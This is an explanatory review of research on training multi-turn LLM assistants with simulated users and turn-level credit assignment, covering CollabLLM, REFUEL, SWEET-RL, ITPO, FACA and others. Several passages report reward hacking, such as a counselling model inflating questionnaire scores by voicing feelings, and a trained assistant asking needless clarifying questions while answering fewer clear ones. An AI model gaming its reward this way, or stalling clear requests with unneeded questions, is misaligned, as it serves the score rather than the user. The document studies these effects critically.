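Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains were 1.8 points on documents, 2 on programming and 4 on maths, where the trained model solved 33 of the 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25. Interactivity rose much more, but training directly rewarded the judge's interactivity score, and the judge is instructed to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. The drop in tokens is more informative, since the assistant wrote less while doing the tasks slightly better.

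The simulator's instructions also favour an assistant that asks questions. They tell GPT-4o-mini to be vague at first, put in little effort, make occasional mistakes such as "climate chnge", and end the chat when satisfied. The simulated user therefore always has the missing facts for the assistant to ask about. Real users may be just as vague, but some do not yet know what they want.

To test whether looking ahead was necessary, Wu and colleagues trained versions for the document task with different rewards. Three rewards scored only the immediate reply, using an LLM judge's rating of its helpfulness, task success alone, or the full formula with no future turns (w = 0). The others used windows of 1, 2 and 3 future turns. These all beat the immediate rewards on wording overlap, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally did better. The team chose w = 2 as a compromise between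 quality and cost.

One programming example shows why the immediate rewards fail. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking any questions, the untrained model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and dropped common words. The trained model first asked which kind of splitting the user wanted. The helpfulness judge preferred the untrained model's reply because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the reward covered two or three further turns, by which time the user's answer had led to a correct function.

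Training on programming also led the model to ask more clarifying questions, some of them needless, about other material. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short stories, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

### What 201 people thought of it

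Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from the original model, the proactive version or CollabLLM, without knowing which. The conversations had to last at least eight exchanges. Participants rated the assistant after every third exchange, and the document and the whole interaction at the end.

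Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. This gap appears to be the study's reported "17.6% increase in user satisfaction". The percentages imply about 60 people per assistant, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. CollabLLM's users also took 10.4% less time than the original model's users and 15.6% less than the proactive version's.

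The average ratings differ much less. Microsoft's own summary of the research, *CollabLLM*, reports that CollabLLM beat the better of the two other assistants by 0.12 points on document quality and 0.14 on the interaction, both on ten-point scales, and saved 129 seconds. The time saving matters to users, but the rating differences are too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60.

The participants' comments are consistent with CollabLLM having learned to ask questions. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". A third said CollabLLM asked for information it already had.

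The study shows that training with a role-playing simulator can produce an assistant that people like at least as much as the original. However, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found no improvement with real people after training against such a simulator.

### REFUEL: learning from the policy's own earlier turns

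CollabLLM's first training sets contain conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future* that such data can be a problem because a policy trained on another model's conversations learns to continue from that model's earlier replies, but in use has to continue from its own. If GPT-4o always asks about the occasion, its conversations contain no hasty birthday speech, and a smaller model trained on them does not learn how to recover from one. Statisticians call this mismatch between the inputs in training and in use covariate shift.

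Their method, REFUEL, avoids the mismatch by having the current policy produce the whole conversation. For each training example, it goes through these steps:

1. Choose a conversation length H between 1 and 5 turns, and a turn h within it.
2. Let the current policy talk with a simulated user for H turns.
3. Go back to turn h, have the policy write a different reply there, and simulate a new continuation up to turn H.
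4. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.

Because the two conversations are identical up to the user's message at turn h, the difference between their scores estimates how much better one reply is than the other, assuming the current policy writes the later replies. The estimate from a single pair of continuations is noisy, but the errors average out over many pairs.

REFUEL turns this difference into an update with the same algebra as DPO. Let A and B be the two replies, R(A) and R(B) the scores of the conversations that followed, p the probabilities under the policy in training, and p0 those at the start of the round. The loss is

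[ (1/η) × ( log(p(A)/p0(A)) − log(p(B)/p0(B)) ) − ( R(A) − R(B) ) ]².

η controls how far the policy may move in one round. Suppose A is the question about the occasion and leads to a conversation that scores 0.8, B is the birthday speech and leads to 0.5, and η is 5. The loss is zero when the bracket with the logarithms equals 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.5, the ratio of the question's probability to the speech's must become about 4.5 times what it was. DPO uses only the fact that A won, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. REFUEL's target is a small change in the ratio when the scores are close and no change when they are equal.

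Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far REFUEL can fall short. Take any other policy for comparison. After T rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an expected score that falls short of the comparison policy's by at most an amount of the order of

H × √(1/T) + H × √(C1 × C2 × ε).

Here, ε is the average squared error in predicting the differences between replies. C1 measures how much more often the comparison policy reaches any given history than the policies in training do, and C2 does the same for replies. The first term shrinks with more rounds, and the second as the predictions improve.

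The bound is useful only if C1 and C2 are not too large. If the current policy almost never asks a question, C2 is very large for a policy that does, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because methods of this kind do not deliberately explore unusual replies. The guarantee also applies to the score that the reward model gives to conversations with the simulated user, which may differ from what real users want.

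### What REFUEL achieved

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user and ArmoRM as the reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts, after each of five turns. The methods in the first four rows of the table use the same kind of loss. They differ in whether the earlier turns come from a dataset or from the policy itself, and in whether training covers only the last reply or replies at any turn, judged by their continuations.

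| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset histories, last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Own histories, last reply | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Dataset histories, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Own histories, any turn (REFUEL, round 1) | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
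| REFUEL, round 2 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Each change alone raises the average win rate by about 2.7 percentage points, and both together raise it by 4.8. With neither change, the advantage over the original model disappears by the fourth turn, whereas REFUEL's advantage grows. In the last two turns, REFUEL beats a model almost nine times its size, but that lead is uncertain because each figure is based on 500 prompts and has a margin of error of about four points. The larger model is still better on average.

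Covariate shift may not explain the whole gain from using the policy's own histories. About 54% of the conversations in the dataset have only one turn and 3% have five, whereas the policy's own conversations are spread evenly across lengths of one to five turns. Models trained on dataset histories were therefore trained much less on long conversations. Comparing the two rows that use the policy's own histories avoids this difference, and training on any turn adds about two points in that comparison.

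The simulated user in this experiment is crude. Its prompt contains the conversation and the question "What question would you ask next?" It cannot answer a question, correct a mistake or leave. Gao and colleagues present one sample conversation as a success because the trained model does not repeat earlier calculations. In that conversation, the user wants to tile a room measuring 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm, and the model converts the second length to 877 cm instead of 777 cm. The simulated user never objects and asks four more questions about tile sizes, all of which the model answers using the wrong length. Training with a simulator that never corrects mistakes or answers questions gives the model little incentive to check its work or ask questions of its own.

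A further experiment replaced the simulator with user questions taken in a fixed order from existing conversations. REFUEL again did best, with win rates of 82.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Training only the last reply, again on the policy's own histories, reached 80.2% and 73.4%. Training on any turn from dataset histories had worked reasonably well with the simulator, but here it fell to 34.4% on UltraInteract, far below the original model. Gao and colleagues do not explain why. Fixed questions also bring back the counterfactual problem, since the user never reacts to what the assistant writes.

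### Clarifying questions and several possible users

In CollabLLM, all simulated continuations of a reply share the same user goal. But Maria's assistant does not know her goal, and the usefulness of a clarifying question depends on how many different goals a user making the same request could have. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated several users who made the same request with different intentions. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had found several acceptable answers to many of these questions, often because they interpreted the question differently. For instance, a question about football can refer to more than one sport.

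For each acceptable answer to a request, there is one simulated user who wants that answer. The model writes six clarifying questions, and every user replies to each one based on the answer they want. After each reply, the model gives that user a final answer. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If the model answers straight away instead, all users get the same answer, and that answer's score is the share of users who wanted it.

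In an invented example, four users make the same request, but each means something different by it. A direct answer suits one of the four users and scores 0.25. A good clarifying question lets the model satisfy three of them and scores 0.75, so it ranks above the direct answer. A vague question helps only one user and also scores 0.25. Ties go to the direct answer so that the model does not learn to ask pointless questions. Zhang and colleagues turn these rankings into pairs for DPO, which they call double-turn preferences.

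They tested the method on three open models, with GPT-4 playing the users. The scores below are F1 values out of 100, which are high only if the system finds most of the expected answers and gives few wrong ones:

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
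| Always asks, trained on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by how the simulated conversation continued did better than ranking them with an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The gain was 4.4 to 5.6 points across all three models. This supports the idea that a question's value depends on the answer it makes possible, and that judges who see only the question tend to miss that value.

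Most of this gain disappears when the model can decide whether to ask. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of requests directly, and its choice to ask or answer matched the annotators' labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, against 52.1% for choosing at random. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be correct (61.9% against 55.4%). Training on simulated outcomes improved the models' choice of question more than their decisions about when to ask.

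The simulated users also already know the answer, unlike a person who types a factual question into Google. Zhang and colleagues discarded simulated users' replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. Always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one meaning, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general, but hints from a user who knows the answer would also raise the score.

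### Looking further ahead in counselling

The success of a counselling session is much harder to judge than the answer to a factual question. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B as a simulated therapist in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who smoked or were obese and varied in age, gender, history and willingness to cooperate.

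At each turn, the therapist model writes N possible replies. After each one, the therapist and the patient exchange K further messages. GPT-3.5 then fills in two questionnaires about the resulting conversation, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the working relationship. The replies with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation continues from the best reply. After training on these pairs with DPO, the therapist model produces the next set of conversations.

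Baruch and colleagues ran seven rounds with K = 0, where GPT-3.5 judges the conversation right after the reply, and seven with K = 5. The average score was 3.45 before training. With K = 0, it peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and fell to 3.57 by the seventh. With K = 5, it was highest in the seventh round, at 3.98. The difference between the two best versions is statistically significant for the working relationship but not for satisfaction or the overall score (p = 0.08).

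The full series is more persuasive than that single comparison, because the version with K = 5 scored higher in all seven rounds. Each round starts from the model the previous one produced, so the results are not seven independent confirmations, but they do suggest that looking ahead kept the training effective for longer.

It is less clear whether the therapist became better at counselling. GPT-3.5 was the patient and the judge in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what GPT-3.5 in particular responds well to. A language model can also easily satisfy some questionnaire items without counselling well. For example, the working-relationship score rises if the therapist shares its feelings or says when it is happy or sad. Baruch and colleagues discuss this risk of reward hacking and note that the judge's scores agreed only moderately with human assessments.

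*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that trains the simulated client along with the coach. The method starts branching at a selected turn, either early or late in the conversation. It simulates the same amount of conversation after each alternative reply at that turn, so that no reply wins merely because its continuation was longer.

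### What the simulations cost

Trying every combination of replies would be far too expensive. Four alternatives at each of five turns already make 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. The methods above save most of this by comparing replies at one point and then continuing from only one of them, but they still need a simulated user for each future. The number of user messages they have to generate is:

| Method | What it simulates | Simulated user messages |
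|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | 3 futures of up to 2 turns after each reply | Up to 6 per reply, or 12 for two replies |
| REFUEL | 2 conversations of up to 5 turns with a shared beginning | 3 per pair on average, 8 at most |
| Double-turn preferences | Every user's answer to each of 6 questions | 6 × the number of users |
| Preference Tree Optimization, K = 5 | 5 messages after each of N replies | 3N + 1 per turn |

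REFUEL can collect about four pairs with the amount of simulation CollabLLM may use for one. Each REFUEL comparison is less certain because it uses only one future per reply, so the method depends on averaging over many pairs. In the counselling method, the simulated patient writes three of the five messages in each future, plus one message to continue the main conversation. With four candidate replies, this takes 13 calls to the simulated patient per turn, compared with one when there is no lookahead (K = 0).

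The amount of simulation grows quickly in online training, where the policy writes a group of replies to each prompt. verl's *Recipe* (2025), an open-source version of CollabLLM, has separate settings for the number of replies, the number of futures per reply and the maximum number of user turns, and the amount of simulation grows with their product. Eight replies with three futures of two turns each would need up to 48 simulated user messages per prompt, as well as the assistant's messages and the judge's scores.

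Simulation can take less computation when the user's answers are known in advance. In *PCQC*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to question simulated patients before choosing a diagnosis from a list. At each turn, Qwen3-8B writes four possible questions, and a patient simulator with access to the patient's complete case record answers all of them. Qwen3-14B then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each question and answer. The conversation continues with one of the questions, and PCQC doesn't simulate any further turns for the other three.

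PCQC turns the four probabilities into advantages the way GRPO does with scores, so training favours the questions whose answers point most strongly to the correct diagnosis. Ordinary GRPO also rewards whole consultations that end in the correct diagnosis.

On average over four medical benchmarks, PCQC chose the correct diagnosis in 63.1% of cases, compared with 58.7% for GRPO alone, and asked 1.5 questions per consultation instead of 2.3. It used four complete consultations per training case, while GRPO alone used 32. Accuracy improved by five to seven percentage points on three benchmarks and hardly at all on the fourth.

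PCQC can stop after one answer because the record determines how the patient would answer any question, and because there is a correct diagnosis to measure progress against. Maria's friend has no such record. Someone could write one for a simulated user that includes the retirement and the illness, but there would still be no correct speech to compare the result with.

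## How is credit for a whole conversation divided among its turns?

Most conversations have no reference answer for each turn, so the only dependable score comes at the end. Suppose that in one rollout the assistant asks Maria's friend what the occasion is, writes a speech full of golf jokes, and then, after the friend objects, writes a good speech without them. The conversation ends well, so it gets a high score. GRPO turns that score into one advantage and applies it to every word the assistant wrote, so training favours the golf jokes as strongly as the question and the corrected speech. In a rollout that ends badly, training makes a good question less likely, along with everything else the assistant wrote.

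These errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, but slowly. Suppose half of all conversations succeed, and asking about the occasion raises the chance of success to 60%. Of every 100 rollouts that contain the question, about 60 push its probability up and 40 push it down, so most of the updates cancel out. Simulating several continuations after each reply gives a more direct estimate of the reply's effect but requires many more simulated messages. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to divide the credit within the rollouts they already have.

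### Learning from pairs of whole conversations

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) is based on the view that people should compare whole conversations rather than judge single turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The opening looks bad in isolation but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. A rater who compares two finished conversations can see how the strategy turned out.

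In MTPO, the policy generates two conversations from the same starting prompt. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, then estimates the probability that one is better than the other. It compares the two directly instead of scoring each separately, as an ordinary reward model would, so it can represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With such preferences there may be no best policy in the usual sense, so MTPO looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

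The verdict covers the whole conversation, but the update requires an advantage for each reply. MTPO therefore trains a value model to estimate, from the conversation so far, how likely the conversation is to win the final comparison. If the estimate is 0.5 before a reply and 0.6 after the user responds, the reply's advantage is roughly +0.1. The full calculation also uses later estimates and includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

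Shani and colleagues tested this on simulated lessons in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who prefers, say, discussion to lectures, but the teacher doesn't know this at the start. Small T5 models played both roles, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference judgements. With a teacher of 770 million parameters, Gemini Ultra preferred MTPO's lessons to those of a teacher trained on judgements of single replies in 72% of comparisons. With 3 billion parameters, it did so in at least 93%. MTPO also beat a teacher trained with an ordinary reward model for whole conversations, in 71% of comparisons at the smaller size and 86% at the larger.

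One of the single-reply baselines, like the lookahead methods, continued the conversation from each of two replies and compared the endings. A weaker judge, Flan-T5 XL, preferred MTPO to this baseline in 63% of comparisons, and rated the baseline no better than one that scored replies by their expected effect without continuing the conversation. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of this kind go out of date as the policy changes during training. REFUEL avoids this problem by simulating new continuations in every round.

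With MTPO, the rater doesn't have to predict how a conversation will continue, but most of the credit assignment is left to the value model. A lesson lasts about ten turns and each verdict covers about twenty replies, so the value model has to be trained on many such verdicts to estimate which replies mattered. Shani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept that uses small models and replaces both the students and the human raters with language models.

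### A critic that can read the reference solution

Assigning credit to each turn is easier if you know what the user wanted. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to a critic, a model that scores replies during training and isn't used afterwards. In the paper's programming task, the assistant gets a brief description of a Python function and can ask a simulated colleague about the details for up to ten rounds. The colleague and the critic can see the reference code, but the assistant cannot. If the reference code handles empty lists in an unusual way, the critic can recognise that a question about empty lists is a good one before the colleague answers it.

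The critic is itself a language model. Its score for a reply is

A(reply) = average over the reply's tokens of log [ q(token) / q0(token) ],

where q is the probability that the critic gives to the token, q0 is the probability before the critic's training, and both depend on the conversation so far and the reference solution. To train the critic, the team takes two conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other, and minimises

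−log sigmoid( β × [ sum of A over the better conversation − sum of A over the worse one ] ).

This is the preference formula for two replies, applied to the sum of the scores for all replies in a conversation. The loss depends only on the sums, so for a single pair of conversations, it is the same however each sum is divided among the turns. Training on thousands of pairs makes the division meaningful, much as a football club can estimate a player's contribution from the results of many matches with different line-ups. Questions that repeatedly appear in the better conversations get higher scores.

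The second stage trains the policy. At each turn of the stored conversations, the policy generates 16 possible replies and the critic ranks them. One reply from the top half and one from the bottom half form a preference pair for DPO. This stage needs no simulated user, because the critic scores the replies without a continuation of the conversation.

The team tested the method on 1,000 programming tasks, counting a task as solved if the function passed ten hidden tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 22.4% before training. Training it with DPO on pairs of whole conversations, with no critic, raised this to 34.4%. Training it with SWEET-RL instead raised it to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. On a second task, web page design, SWEET-RL had a 48.2% win rate against GPT-4o, compared with 42.8% for DPO on whole conversations.

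Most of the benefit came from the reference solution. Without it, the critic produced a policy that solved only 31.2% of the programming tasks, fewer than DPO on whole conversations, which doesn't divide credit among turns. The critic also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training examples, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO, and it overtook DPO only with more. Averaging over tokens was also essential. When the team used the sum instead, the policy learned to write shorter and shorter replies and solved 3.6% of the tasks.

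A critic with hidden information can also reward lucky guesses. If that information includes Maria's retirement, the critic may give a high score to a retirement speech that the assistant wrote without asking. The policy cannot learn to guess correctly in general because it lacks the hidden information, but the high scores add noise.

### Dividing the final score by learned shares

Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO) needs no reference solution at the moment of assigning credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a reward model alongside the policy, using only the final score R of each rollout, which lies between 0 and 1. As in SWEET-RL, the score of a token is β times the logarithm of a probability ratio. The score S(k) of turn k is the sum over the tokens in that reply, and S is the sum over all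 turns. Training minimises

−[ R log sigmoid(S) + (1 − R) log(1 − sigmoid(S)) ],

which pushes S up after successful conversations and down after failures.

The turn scores can serve directly as rewards, but their scale drifts during training. A second version, Norm-ITPO, therefore uses them only to decide how to divide the final score:

reward for turn k = R × e^(S(k)/η) / [ e^(S(1)/η) + … + e^(S(K)/η) ].

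The temperature η controls how uneven the division is. When it is close to zero, the highest-scoring turn gets everything, and when it is very large, all turns get equal shares. Take the rollout with the golf jokes, a final score of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and invented turn scores:

| Turn | Turn score | Share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the occasion | 2 | 67% | 0.60 |
| Writes golf jokes | 0 | 9% | 0.08 |
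| Repairs the speech | 1 | 24% | 0.22 |

The jokes still get a small positive reward. GRPO makes them less likely only if the group's average reward at the same turn is above 0.08.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct playing the user. The maths and document tasks followed CollabLLM's set-up, and the third task was medical consultations. With GRPO, different ways of assigning the reward gave these results:

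| Reward for each turn | Maths accuracy (%) | Documents (BLEU) | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full final score for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares from an LLM judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Separate reward for each token | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Norm-ITPO also beat the undivided final score on all three tasks with two other training algorithms. Its advantage on documents may be partly due to length, since the GRPO policy trained on the undivided score wrote about 360 tokens per conversation and the Norm-ITPO policy wrote about 980. The reported 34.4% gain in maths with one of the other algorithms may be partly due to shorter output, since the score penalises length and Norm-ITPO wrote less than half as much. Accuracy alone rose from 29.1% to 32.5%.

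To check the turn scores, three people picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 16 expected from random picks. The sample is small, but the result suggests that final scores alone are enough to identify many of the turns that people consider decisive.

### A reward for learning about the user

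A clarifying question often has no visible effect on the task until much later, although it changes what the assistant knows straight away. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward that change. They assume that each user belongs to one of several types, such as students who learn best from stories or from hands-on work. The assistant starts with a belief b, a probability for each type, and a user model updates it after every follow-up. The extra reward at turn t is

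γ φ(b after the turn) − φ(b before the turn),

where φ measures how good the belief is and γ discounts later rewards. One natural choice for φ is the probability that the belief gives to the user's true type, which developers know because they chose it for the simulator.

Suppose there are three types of student, so the assistant initially gives the true type a probability of 0.33. A question about how the student likes to learn raises it to 0.70, a lecture leaves it there, and a well-chosen exercise raises it to 0.90. With γ = 1, the rewards for the three turns are 0.37, 0 and 0.20. They sum to 0.57, the difference between the last probability and the first, so extra turns that teach the assistant nothing don't increase the total. If the reward at each turn were instead the current probability, these three turns would total 2.30, and each further turn of small talk would add 0.90. *TRACE*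 (2026) applies the same principle to agents on long tasks, crediting each turn with the change in the estimated outcome of the task.

Another advantage of rewards based on a difference is that adding them leaves the best policy unchanged, so they can speed up learning without changing its goal. Wan and colleagues take this result from an earlier theorem, which relies on the terms cancelling out over an indefinitely long, discounted future. In a conversation that ends after a few turns, the value of the assistant's last belief about the user remains as a bonus unless developers remove it, so the assistant keeps some incentive to learn about the user for its own sake.

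The team tested the reward on the same kind of simulated lessons that MTPO used and on fitness advice, where the right exercise depended on hidden traits such as age, personality and injuries. With simulated users, the assistant trained with this reward learned more about the user and adapted better than one trained only on the final score. The method requires a fixed list of types that matter for the task, and no such list would have included Maria retiring because she is ill.

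### FACA: taking credit from the next follow-up

In a simulated conversation, the user reacts to every reply except perhaps the last. Ordinary GRPO uses these reactions only as context for the assistant's next reply. Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, also uses each reaction as evidence about the reply that prompted it.

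The assistant provides customer service to a simulated customer, using software tools for tasks such as changing a booking. The final score is 1 if the company's records end up correct and 0 otherwise. The assistant may call several tools before it replies to the customer, and FACA treats everything between two customer messages as one turn.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer. Along with each message, it writes a private label for what the customer is doing, which the assistant never sees. FACA converts the label into a reaction score f for the preceding turn:

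- **+1** if the customer supplies a fact that the assistant asked for, agrees to a proposal, or ends the conversation satisfied
- **0** if the customer is vague or the label is unreadable
- **−1** if the customer asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal, or changes the goal

In Maria's case, asking about the occasion would score +1 because the friend would answer the question. The birthday speech would probably score −1 because the friend would object.

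For each task, the policy produces a group of rollouts. FACA compares the final scores R across the group, as GRPO does, and separately compares the reaction scores of all rollouts at the same turn number:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) + λ × (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f).

Here is the calculation at one turn for four rollouts, with λ = 0.5:

| Rollout | Final score | Reaction | Outcome advantage | Reaction advantage | Total |
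|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.45 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −1.00 | +0.90 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | +1.00 | −1.51 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.15 |

The final scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reactions average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.83. Rollouts 1 and 3 both succeeded, so GRPO would give their turns equal credit. FACA gives much less credit to the turn in rollout 3 because the user objected to it, and a later turn that fixed the problem can earn more. Rollout 2 failed, but its turn went well, so that turn's probability falls less than that of the turn in rollout 4.

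Even so, the turn that drew an objection in rollout 3 becomes slightly more probable. Zhao and colleagues keep λ at 0.5 so that the verified outcome normally outweighs the simulator's reaction, which limits the scope for reward hacking. A sufficiently unusual reaction can still reverse the sign. They trained with groups of eight, and if seven reactions are +1 and one is −1, the −1 has a reaction advantage of about −2.6. Multiplying by λ gives about −1.3, which is enough to turn an outcome advantage of +1 negative.

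### What the reactions added

The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on airline and retail tasks, three times with FACA and three times with the final score alone. It then tested them on nine sets of tasks, two of which, called Telecom, involved repairing a customer's phone service. The average success rate rose by 5.91 percentage points for the smaller model and 10.22 for the larger one, and FACA was ahead in all six pairs of runs. Splitting the published results into Telecom and the rest gives, in per cent:

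| Test sets | 8B, final score only | 8B, FACA | 14B, final score only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Two Telecom sets | 30.3 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 83.2 |
| Other seven | 35.9 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |

For the larger model, almost the whole gain comes from Telecom, which was not part of the reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In Telecom, customers have to change phone settings and report what happens, so their follow-up often shows whether the last instruction worked. In an airline task, the decisive step may be a database change that the customer cannot see.

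The failures also suggest that much of the gain may come from recovering from one mistake and leaving the customer's phone to the customer. Some tools in Telecom belong to that phone, and an assistant that keeps trying to use them itself reaches an error limit, which ends the conversation. In one pair of 14B runs, FACA solved 73 tasks in the first Telecom set that the model trained on final scores failed, and that model had hit the error limit in 68 of them.

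A set of controls with the 8B model tested whether the reactions themselves mattered:

| Reaction scores | All nine sets | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Correct turn, λ = 0.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| Correct turn, λ = 0.5 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Random | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Reversed, λ = −0.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Attaching each reaction to the wrong turn removed the entire benefit, as did replacing the reactions with random ones. The gain therefore depends on what the customer did and when, not just on giving different turns different advantages. Each control is a single training run, but the full method beat both controls by several times the typical difference between repeated runs.

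The labels may be more informative than real follow-ups because the simulator is given the customer's goal and instructed to confirm the right action and push back on a wrong one. A label therefore partly reflects whether the assistant was correct. But some labels are misleading, since an assistant gets +1 for a needless question if the customer answers it, and −1 for correctly refusing a request if the customer protests.

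FACA's lead carried over to two other benchmarks without further training, though less convincingly. On Pare-Bench, where an assistant on a phone has to offer help before the user asks, the 8B model solved 15 of 143 tasks instead of 9, and the 14B model solved 19 instead of 15. On Co-Gym, where the user and assistant work on shared documents, FACA was ahead on most measures but slightly behind on completing travel plans.

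### Other ways to combine turn and conversation scores

FACA compares a turn with the same turn in other rollouts. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, compare it with the other turns in its own rollout. Their benchmark covers emotionally difficult conversations, such as comforting someone or refusing a request without making the user angrier. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The turn score r is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the rise in the relationship, divided by 100. The advantage is

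A = outcome advantage + 15 × (r − mean of r over the conversation).

If three replies improve the user's state by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, the mean is 0.06 and the adjustments are +0.60, −0.15 and −0.45. The adjustments add up to zero, so the turn scores shift credit between replies without changing the total for the conversation. The drawback is that the second and third replies both helped but lose credit only because the first helped more.

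With Qwen3-Max simulating the user, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from −22.4 to +22.4. A score of 0 means the user ends up no better or worse than at the start, and 100 means a realistic good outcome. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, simulated the user, the trained model still averaged +16.6. Training on the final score alone gave −4.9, and adding the turn scores without subtracting their mean gave +10.0. Raising the weight from 15 to 20 also lowered the average.

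Turn scores and final scores can also differ so much in size that the smaller one has little effect. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training a sales agent. Simple rules score each reply for repetition, length and tone, while the conversation as a whole earns a reward for making the sale and complying with regulations. If conversation advantages typically vary by 10 and turn advantages by 0.5, adding them and then standardising the sum shrinks the turn signal to about 0.05. The paper's dual-horizon method standardises each kind separately before adding them, so both start with a typical size of 1. FACA does the same with outcomes and reactions.

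With simulated customers, the dual-horizon agent made a sale in 24.4% of conversations, compared with 22.9% for GRPO, and its repetition between turns fell from 15.3% to 2.7%. Separate standardisation explains little of the sales gain, because the agent still made a sale in 24.1% of conversations without it. It had a larger effect on the compliance score, raising it from 64.1 to 66.7.

### When turn credit helps and when it adds noise

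Turn-level credit is most useful when all the rollouts in a group get the same final score. During FACA's training, all rollouts succeeded or all failed in 39% of groups for the 8B model and 31% for the 14B model, so the outcome advantages in those groups were zero. The customers' reactions could still differ between rollouts, which gave the policy a signal to learn from.

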